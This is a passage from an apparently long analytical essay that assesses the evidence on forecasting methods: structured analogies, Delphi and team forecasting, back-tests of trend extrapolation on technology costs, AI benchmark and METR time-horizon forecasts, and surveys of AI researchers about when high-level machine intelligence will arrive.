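Structured analogies did better on seven of the eight conflicts (p = 0.04, one-tailed), and the share of wrong forecasts fell from 68% to 54%. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same main results. Discussing the case with colleagues made no difference.

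The fixed rule seems to have helped. Green and Armstrong also asked the experts for their own predictions after the exercise, and 42% of these were right. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45%. Four other rules, which pooled all 210 analogies, scored only 39 or 40%.

In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight conflicts. Using unaided judgement, the experts were barely more accurate than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

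The experiment's main weakness is that people were not randomly assigned to groups. Green and Armstrong first sent out equal numbers of each version of the questionnaire, but few people returned the more demanding ones, so most later appeals asked for structured analogies with collaboration. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they wanted experts, not a representative sample. But random assignment is meant to make groups comparable, whoever is in them, and people willing to fill in a longer form may also be more careful forecasters.

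The forecasts that Green and Armstrong counted as unaided judgement also included 44 from experts who had been asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. These were the only "unaided" forecasts for the takeover and the dam dispute. Structured analogies had their biggest lead in the dam dispute, 92% to 50%.

The published percentages can be used to count everyone under the method Green and Armstrong asked them to use. Structured analogies then score about 43% and unaided judgement about 32% for the six conflicts with people in both groups. The lead is still sizeable, but it comes from four of the six conflicts, and the same statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

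The 60% figure deserves less weight than the 46%. The experts with two analogies and direct experience were not assigned to that group, so they may have been better forecasters anyway. The 60% is also an average over eight conflicts from only 23 forecasts, about three per conflict.

### Later trials

The follow-up trials mostly used a simpler version called semi-structured analogies, in which experts list and rate their analogies but then make the forecast themselves. This version omits the rule that seemed to help in the original experiment.

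Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, tried structured analogies in a small pilot with people who had moderate expertise. They found no statistical evidence that the method was better or worse than unaided judgement, and thought that participants had trouble recalling analogies.

*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger trial, in which 55 experts made forecasts about two government schemes. One subsidised laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. The experts forecast four take-up rates and the number of weeks until half of the eligible students had joined the laptop scheme. Twenty experts used unaided judgement and another twenty used semi-structured analogies. The average percentage error was 95% with unaided judgement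 and 87% with analogies, a relative improvement of 8.4%. Analogies did better on three questions and worse on two.

Of the questions in these trials, the one about weeks came closest to a forecast of when something would happen. Green and Armstrong's outcomes didn't specify timing. Half of the students had joined after three and a half weeks. The experts who used analogies missed by five weeks on average, which was better than the seven and a half weeks for unaided judgement but still longer than the period they were trying to predict.

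In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami asked business students about a disguised space mission. All the students answered two yes-or-no questions correctly, so the methods can be compared only on a five-option question that guessing would get right 20% of the time. On that question, 22.6% of students were right using unaided judgement and 27.3% using semi-structured analogies. The same class used unaided judgement first and analogies second, and the percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44. If those are the counts, the rate rose only because fewer students took part the second time.

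Litsiou and colleagues also cite an estimate by Armstrong and Green that structured analogies reduce error by 40% on average, based on ten comparisons from three studies. This is about twice the reduction in the original experiment and nearly five times the reduction in Nikolopoulos's trial. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that extra training in structured analogies improved the forecasts of a small pool of experts. The method probably helps a little when people can think of good analogies, but the evidence for a large effect is weak.

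### Delphi and group discussion

Participants in a Delphi study stay anonymous, which should stop a dominant person from swaying the group. Nikolopoulos and colleagues put ten of their experts through two rounds of Delphi and had five others meet for dinner and a discussion. They report improvements over unaided judgement of 27% for Delphi and 54.4% for the discussion group.

Most of the Delphi group's advantage existed before anyone received feedback. In the first round its members used unaided judgement, as did the twenty people in the comparison group, yet their average percentage error was about 76%, compared with 95% for the comparison group. After feedback, the Delphi group's error fell to 69%. So roughly three-quarters of its advantage came from having better forecasters, or from luck.

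The discussion group had a similar advantage, because the researchers had picked its five members for their high expertise. Working alone with analogies, the members had an average error of about 64%, which fell to 43% when they agreed on a joint forecast. Averaging their separate forecasts would have produced part of that fall without any discussion. For example, if one person guesses ten points too high and another ten points too low, their average is exactly right.

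In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe reports a much larger laboratory experiment, with 227 participants and 11 groups for each method. Nominal groups, the fourth method, are structured meetings. The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi was as accurate as ordinary meetings on eight of the ten questions and more accurate on two, while prediction markets were less accurate than meetings on three and never more accurate. But participants estimated percentages that were already facts, and nobody in a group had information that the others lacked. Exchanging information is one of the main reasons to consult a group about the future, so a benefit was hard to show in this setting.

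### The Good Judgment Project

The best randomised evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2011. Five university teams competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of the year. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years and 199 questions.

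In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training, training in scenarios or training in probability. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends where possible and avoid overconfidence. Separately, the researchers assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team that shared information online. Another group traded in a prediction market.

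The table shows average Brier scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2, on which a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
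| Superforecaster teams | | 0.19 |

Probability training reduced the error of people working alone by 8 to 10%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by about 18%. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that teams had an advantage of about 10% across the whole tournament. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this in their main tests, both effects remained statistically significant in both years. Being in a team helped more than seeing other people's forecasts without discussing them, which resembles the feedback in a Delphi study.

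Working in a team helped more close to the outcome. In the first year, untrained teams scored 0.42 in the first week of a question and untrained individuals scored 0.44. By the last week, the teams scored 0.22 and the individuals 0.31. Sharing news helps most once relevant news has come out, and a forecast of AI in 2040 is more like a forecast from the first week than one from the last. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days and at most 418.

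Superforecasters did far better than everyone else, but the comparison wasn't randomised. Mellers and colleagues put the top 2% of the first year's forecasters together in teams for the second year, without leaving a random half of them in ordinary groups. The superforecasters' scores therefore combine their skill with the benefit of working with each other. The result does suggest that differences between people can be bigger than the effect of a short course, which is a problem for any study that lets different people use different methods.

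*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later reanalysis, disputes the effects of training and teams. It used a statistical model of the kind used to score exams, which estimates each person's underlying ability from their answers. When other variables were controlled for, the effects on ability shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers and colleagues had already checked whether trained people and teams did better only because they forecast later or updated more often, and found that the effects remained.

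The disagreement is partly about what to measure. If being in a team leads people to update more often, their forecasts may improve even though their ability hasn't. Someone who wants accurate forecasts would still choose the team. But teams would lose that benefit in a survey where people give a date only once.

The project's largest reported gain came from combining forecasts statistically. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best algorithms beat a simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. This gain can't be credited to the algorithms alone, because the project also used training, teams and superforecasters. Researchers can measure an algorithm's effect without assigning people to different methods, by applying several algorithms to the same forecasts and comparing the scores.

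None of these experiments isolates the effect of using past cases, because the probability module covered it alongside several other habits. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 55,000 written explanations from the same tournament. They cite earlier work that found comparing a question with a class of similar cases to be among the strongest correlates of accuracy. But forecasters chose how to reason, so good forecasters may simply be more likely to write such comparisons.

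### An AI question worked through

Suppose an administrator wants to know how long it will take, from the first commercial sale of AI agents, for half of all firms with at least ten employees to use them every week. The possible outcomes are A (under 5 years), B (5 to 10), C (10 to 20) and D (more than 20, or never). Five experts each provide two analogies. All the ratings below and the outcomes assigned to the past technologies are invented.

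| Expert | Closest analogy | Second analogy | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office e-mail: 7, B | Electric motors in factories: 5, D | B |
| 2 | Cloud software: 8, B | Personal computers: 6, C | B |
| 3 | Electric motors in factories: 8, D | Personal computers: 6, C | D |
| 4 | Personal computers: 7, C | Office e-mail: 6, B | C |
| 5 | Cloud software: 6, B | Industrial robots: 4, D | B |

Green and Armstrong's rule gives one forecast per expert, which the administrator then has to combine. The simplest way is to take the most common answer, which is B, the forecast from three of the five experts. Treating each answer's share of the experts as a rough probability gives 60% for B and 20% each for C and D.

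Suppose the experts then discuss whether e-mail and cloud software are good comparisons. A firm can start using either without changing much else, whereas it may have to reorganise its work to use AI agents, as it did with electric motors. The experts accept this argument and lower every rating for e-mail and cloud software by three points. Experts 1 and 5 switch to D, and expert 2 switches to C. The count is now three for D, two for C and none for B, so the forecast changes from 5–10 years to more than 20 years, although the experts have learned nothing new about AI.

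The forecast also depends on the rule used to derive it from the ratings. If the administrator instead adds up the ratings for each outcome, B wins with 27 points under the original ratings, but C wins under the revised ones with 19, ahead of D with 17 and B with 15. With the same revised ratings, one rule gives a forecast of 10 to 20 years and the other gives more than 20. An administrator who picks the rule after seeing the ratings can therefore choose the forecast.

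### Whether the results apply to AI

The trials of structured analogies described above concern conflicts, government schemes and a space mission, not AI. How well the method would work for AI therefore depends on how closely an AI question resembles the questions in those trials.

The main objection to structured analogies is still that AGI has no close precedents. Defenders of the method can reply that the similarity ratings will show this. If the best analogy anyone can find is rated 3 out of 10, readers can see how weak the forecast's basis is, which they couldn't learn from an expert who just names a date.

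That reply is only partly right. The low rating appears on the form but doesn't affect the forecast, because Green and Armstrong's rule picks the most similar analogy even if it is hardly similar. An administrator could set a minimum rating, say 5, and report that the method gives no answer when no analogy reaches it. The ratings are also opinions, so someone who already expects rapid change can rate e-mail highly and electric motors low, and the procedure will return the date they started with. The procedure does at least show other people which comparison to dispute.

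The objection is weaker for questions about how people and organisations respond to AI. Firms have adopted new technologies before, governments have regulated them, and experts may have direct experience of several cases. Structured analogies are therefore more promising for forecasting the spread and effects of AI than for predicting when AGI will arrive. A trial on adoption questions that resolve within a year or two could test this inexpensively.

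## Back-tests of trend extrapolation

Experiments with human forecasters are slow and cover few events, but researchers can test a rule for extending a trend thousands of times on old data because the rule is only a formula. In a back-test, they pick a past date, apply the rule to only the data up to that date, and compare its forecast with what followed. They can test every rule on the same series from the same starting dates. This avoids the main problem with the old forecasts that Mullins scored, which is that the forecasters chose their own methods and questions.

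Few studies of trend extrapolation include a back-test. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) read 327 articles in full and kept only the 25 that described their technique and data clearly and measured the technique's error on data held back from the fit.

### How a back-test can flatter a method

A method will look too good if researchers test it on trends they already know lasted. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with cost data for 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole period. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the start of that series could not have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond got similar results on random halves of the remaining 53 technologies, but this doesn't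 show how the method would have done on the 13 they dropped.

Selection can also happen before researchers choose their data. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data. Products that failed early seldom leave such records. Back-tests of AI trends have a similar problem, because an indicator that has risen for years attracts more attention than one that stalled.

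The other danger is using information from after the forecast date. The clearest example is fitting a curve to a whole series and treating the close fit as a successful prediction. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula by the economist William Nordhaus that fitted past costs well but made large, erratic errors when predicting later years, and they dropped it from their main comparison. Researchers can also use later information by trying several formulas, or several lengths of history, and reporting the one that worked.

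### Extrapolation rules on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues compared six rules for predicting the cost of one unit of a technology, such as a transistor or a kilogram of a chemical. The best known is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost *c* falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, first proposed for aircraft, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production *x* doubles:

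$$\text{Moore: } c = B e^{-at} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = B x^{-w}$$

A third rule, Goddard's, uses annual production instead of the cumulative total. The other three are a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

For each technology and each possible starting year, the team fitted the rules to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year. They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, so a forecast of twice the true cost is as large an error as a forecast of half.

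Wright's law did best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. Goddard's rule was worse at short lead times. The combination of Wright and Goddard was worse at long lead times, probably because its extra parameter made it fit noise in the past data. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

The narrow lead of Wright's law also depends on information that a real forecaster lacks. The law predicts cost from production, so a forecaster must first predict production to predict the cost in a given year. The back-test used actual production instead. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. The two rules' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

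The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, with *x* = *Ae*<sup>*gt*</sup>. Solving for *t* and putting the result into Moore's law gives

$$c \propto x^{-a/g}$$

which is Wright's law with *w* = *a*/*g*. Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies, and the measured values of *w* were close to *a*/*g*. The rules would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or stalled, but the data contained too few such cases to show which would then be right. When Moore's and Wright's laws agree about a technology's future, their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence from either one.

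### How errors grow with lead time

A forecaster also needs to know how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond answered this by treating the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n* with variance *K*²:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In this model, a shock is permanent. If a raw material becomes scarce and costs jump one year, the following years start from the higher level. A conventional trend line instead assumes that costs will return to the line.

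The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and add τ times this estimate. The error has two sources, the mistake in the estimated drift and the shocks still to come:

$$\text{error} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{\tau} n_{t+i}$$

The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τ*K*². An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. Since the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, the variance from that source is τ²*K*²/*m*. Together they give

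$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/*m* term comes from estimating the drift from a limited history, and more data reduces it. The two terms are equal when the lead time is as long as the history. At longer lead times, uncertainty about the drift contributes more to the variance. The table gives the variances in units of *K*².

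| Lead time in years | From future shocks | From the slope, 5 years of data | Total, 5 years of data | Total, 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 45 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with lead time roughly as predicted, but they were about twice as large, probably because a shock in one year tends to continue into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and fitted it to the observed errors. The adjusted formula therefore relies on the outcomes being forecast, but fitting one parameter to more than 6,000 forecasts leaves little room for overfitting.

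The simple formula gives a chance of about 1% that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, based on 33 years of data, an average annual price fall of about 10% and a *K* of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond put the chance at about 5% after allowing for persistent shocks.

Two more of their results bear on AI. Progress tended to be slower than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years, even though they had removed the technologies that showed no clear improvement. Forecasts also improved with more years of past data, up to the 16 years they tested, as one would expect if each technology's rate of progress is stable. If the rate changes, old data can make a forecast worse, and the formula doesn't account for that.

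### Experts and models on energy costs

The studies by Nagy and by Farmer and Lafond compare formulas with one another or with a theory of their errors. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared models' forecasts of energy costs with forecasts from expert elicitation, in which specialists give a range of possible values with probabilities. They could check both against 2019 costs for six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a co-author's institute, describes four models, which relate cost either to time or to cumulative installed capacity.

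The models did better than the experts overall. This is stronger evidence than the gap in accuracy between trend and expert forecasts in Mullins's data, where the two methods mostly covered different subjects. The comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because the experts had to make their forecasts before the outcome, while researchers could apply the models afterwards. Even if the models use only old data, the people choosing them know which kinds of model have since become respected.

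All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy and market forces. If they are right, the six technologies are not six independent tests, because the same changes affected several of them. Averaging the experts' forecasts with the models' would not have removed the error, because both were wrong in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts overestimated progress, so extrapolation does not always underestimate it.

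Meng and colleagues also forecast the 2030 costs of ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which is risky because the experts' earlier forecasts had been less accurate.

Experts may be more useful if they supply inputs to a model. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) in which experts rate the complexity of a technology's design and how much each installation must be customised. The researchers then use past data on similar technologies to turn these ratings into a rate of cost reduction. In a check on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. Wider ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs, so this result needs to be judged alongside their width.

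### Benchmark scores

AI has no unit cost that tracks ability, so forecasters usually extrapolate from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. These scores form short data series because, as Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then get nearly everything right, and the scores no longer measure progress.

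David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early test, related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, to the computing power used in training. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual tasks. That matters for anyone worried about one particular ability, such as writing malicious code.

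Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods of predicting the benchmark scores of the best available models. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used that compute. The simplest methods fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores, because a score cannot go below 0 or above 100%. The others use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score. One measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks.

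They applied the methods to 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and used each method to predict the second, third and fourth groups, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
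| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date gave more accurate forecasts than compute on two of the three routes. It is also easier to obtain, because companies publish it but often keep compute secret. Compute may still matter, because the amount used in large training runs has been doubling about every nine months, which makes release date partly a proxy for compute, much as time was a proxy for production in Nagy's data.

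The differences between the better methods are too small to support a firm ranking. There were few frontier models to predict, and some test windows covered only two months. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as assuming that the best score will not change. Elo ratings may contain some later information, since a model's rating depends on the other models in the pool, including ones released after it.

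In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 by predicting Elo from date and then score from Elo. They expected the best agents to solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 66% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For a simple agent of their own design, they expected 54% and 55%, respectively. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline.

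The 87% forecast was somewhat too high. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a score of 80.9% for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the highest published by January. The miss of about six points is within the typical error of the back-test. The best public agent known to use the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 62.2%, so a forecast of no further progress would have been about 19 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

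Faulty problems may explain part of the miss. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so very high scores could partly reflect memorization. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted a curve that rises to 100%, which seemed reasonable before anyone knew how many problems were faulty.

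Anthropic's result doesn't show whether the 54% forecast was right, because the forecast was for a plain agent with a limit of 50 messages and only brief instructions specific to the benchmark. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tracks SWE-bench Verified scores up to July 2026, but it records them as each source reported them, and developers get such scores with their own agents. Scoring the forecast would require running the original agent with the models available in January 2026.

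Some of the other forecasts have such wide intervals that they are almost impossible to get wrong. Pimpale and colleagues expected an agent to match the RE-Bench expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval covers almost any outcome that people were seriously discussing in early 2025, so a result inside it would be little evidence that the method works.

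### The record of METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon avoids the upper limit of a percentage score, since tasks can always get longer. To check the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, one can compare the 50% time horizons of two models released exactly nine months apart. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November. With a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, the forecast for the later date is

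$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

The forecast is less than half the measured value and falls just below METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Assuming no progress would have been much less accurate, missing by a factor of more than five. Measured by squared errors on a logarithmic scale, the seven-month trend has a skill of about 0.79 relative to that baseline.

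*Time Horizon 1.1* also gives doubling times for more recent periods. The table applies each to the same nine months. Its last column uses 256 minutes, the value for Claude Opus 4.5 reduced by 20%, for reasons explained below.

| Doubling time | Implied time horizon, 24 November 2025 | Error against 320 minutes | Error against 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (seven-month trend) | 150 minutes | 2.1 times too low | 1.7 times too low |
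| 196 days (fit since 2019) | 158 minutes | 2.0 times too low | 1.6 times too low |
| 131 days (fit since 2023) | 254 minutes | 1.3 times too low | About right |
| 89 days (fit since 2024) | 503 minutes | 1.6 times too high | 2.0 times too high |

Crediting the 89-day or 131-day trend with a better forecast would be unfair, because METR calculated both in January 2026 from data that included Claude Opus 4.5 and the models released shortly before it. A forecaster in February 2025 could have chosen to start the fit in 2024, but would have had far fewer data points and might have got a different doubling time. A fair test would refit each window using only the models available by then.

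It is hard to know in advance which window to use. Farmer and Lafond's results favour using as much history as possible. By their formula, uncertainty about the slope would account for only about a tenth of the error variance in a nine-month forecast based on six years of data. A miss by a factor of two is therefore more likely to come from a change in the trend or from noise in individual models' results. A shorter window would adapt sooner to a change in the trend, but a few unusually good models would also distort its slope more easily.

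Which forecast was more accurate also depends on how error is measured. The 207-day forecast was closer in minutes, missing by 170 rather than 183, while the 89-day forecast was closer as a ratio. Ratios suit a quantity that grows by doubling, but someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could make either forecast look better.

METR also revised the outcome. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon by more than about 14% and left the starting value unchanged, the 207-day forecast would be more accurate than the 89-day forecast even when error is measured as a ratio.

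METR had also revised its tasks earlier, between versions 1.0 and 1.1. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) used seven systems measured on both versions to estimate that a doubling on the old version corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the change of test.

A fairer test of the 89-day trend came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, about a week after METR published the trend on 29 January 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, an 89-day doubling time implies about nine and a half hours for the new model, and a 207-day doubling time implies about seven. METR measured about 12 hours. If the starting value were 20% lower, both forecasts would miss by more, but the 89-day trend would still be closer. This test covers only one model from one company,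 about a week ahead, so it can't show which trend will be more accurate over several years.

The length of METR's tasks limits back-tests over longer periods. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. It evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Starting from 60 minutes in February 2025, the 207-day trend implies under four hours by March 2026, so it was clearly too slow. The 89-day trend implies around 20 hours, which METR's result can neither confirm nor rule out. Until METR has longer tasks, its measurements can't show that a forecast above 16 hours was too high.

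## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers can be surveyed about things that nobody can yet measure, such as when machines will outperform people at every task, known as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But respondents don't have to base their answers on data, and the published forecast also depends on how the organisers combine thousands of guesses.

### Four rounds of one questionnaire

The AI Impacts series began in 2016. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes and offered a payment. The invitation didn't mention the subject, because people with strong views about AI might otherwise have been keener to reply.

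The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences, and the 2023 round on six venues. AI Impacts kept the questions mostly the same so it could compare the rounds. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and about 10% in the latest round, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The 2016 respondents estimated that HLMI was 45 years away and the full automation of labour 122 years away, which the table shows as dates. The later dates come from VentureBeat, Sarma and colleagues, and Portfolio. Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

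| Round | Venues | Invitations | Answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | About 4,271 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

### From three numbers to a curve

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. A fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. A fixed-years question asks for the chance that HLMI will exist within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

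Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative form *G* starts at zero and rises towards 100%, with a shape *k* and a scale *θ* that they could adjust. For each person they chose the values that brought the curve closest to the three pairs of years *t* and probabilities *p*:

$$\min_{k,\theta}\ \sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(G(t_j;k,\theta)-p_j\bigr)^2$$

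They then averaged the curves of all *N* respondents, year by year:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G(t;k_i,\theta_i)$$

The date that newspapers report is the year *F* reaches 50%, so it is not the middle respondent's answer, although people often call it the median.

Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In a 2019 survey of the same kind of researchers, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues combined the curves differently. They took the median of the respondents' shape parameters and the median of their scale parameters, then drew a single curve from those two numbers (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022).

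Suppose three researchers put the 50% point 10, 20 and 100 years away, and each thinks the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. Averaging their curves gives a 50% chance after about 23 years and a 90% chance after about 175. Taking the median of the curves' parameters instead gives 20 and 66 years. The 50% dates are close, but the 90% dates are more than a century apart because the most sceptical researcher's forecast keeps the average curve low for decades without affecting the median in this way.

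Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. Their method gave a steeper curve but almost the same 50% year. When they applied it to the 2016 answers, the HLMI date moved only from 2061 to 2058. They also warn that a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive.

### Two wordings, two dates

Researchers give inconsistent answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, even though both sets of answers are points on the same curve. Grace and colleagues found that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question they asked, and in 2019 the fixed-probabilities version produced waiting times 57% shorter. At that rate, a wait of 50 years under the fixed-years wording becomes about 21 under the fixed-probabilities wording. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which version is more accurate,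 so they averaged the two.

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for the full automation of labour is even larger. In the 2023 round, the dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a difference of 69 years. The HLMI question is about tasks, whereas labour counts as fully automatable when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up every occupation.

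AI Impacts assigns respondents to the two questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap in their answers. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may well have read the question that way, but the definition covers only whether the machines could be built. Some may have thought that a job includes things that aren't tasks, such as taking responsibility for a decision. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts finds the size of the gap unclear and thinks the different definitions and ways of asking explain part of it.

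The 2016 answers about single occupations are just as hard to reconcile. HLMI would have to do AI research better than people, yet respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and machines that could replace AI researchers only after 109 years. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and 124 years.

Nobody has to wait for HLMI to learn something about accuracy from such gaps. Let *a* and *b* be the dates that two wordings produce for the same event, and let *T* be the year in which it happens. Whatever *T* turns out to be,

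$$|a-T|+|b-T|\ \ge\ |a-b|$$

If HLMI and full automation arrive in the same year, the errors in the forecasts of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation must add up to at least 69 years, an average of at least 34.5. For example, if both arrive in 2047, the first forecast is exactly right and the second is 69 years off. If both arrive in 2080, each forecast is off by more than 30 years. Even if full automation came ten years after HLMI, the average error would be at least 29.5 years.

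The same reasoning applies to probabilities. If one wording yields a 50% chance of HLMI by some year and the other yields 20%, their average Brier score will be 0.0225 worse than that of a forecast at the 35% midpoint, whether or not HLMI arrives by then. In general, the penalty is a quarter of the squared gap between the two probabilities.

This limit applies to a survey that uses only one of the two wordings. The average of the two dates, about 2081, could still be exactly right. But AI Impacts reports the dates separately, and anyone who quotes only the HLMI date has chosen a wording, perhaps without knowing it. A careful reader would treat the gap between the dates as part of the forecast's uncertainty, in addition to the spread of opinion among respondents.

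### Why the date moved

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round. The rounds were about fourteen months apart. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during the first of these intervals, so researchers may have changed their forecasts because of what they learned. The answers may also be unstable, or different people may have replied.

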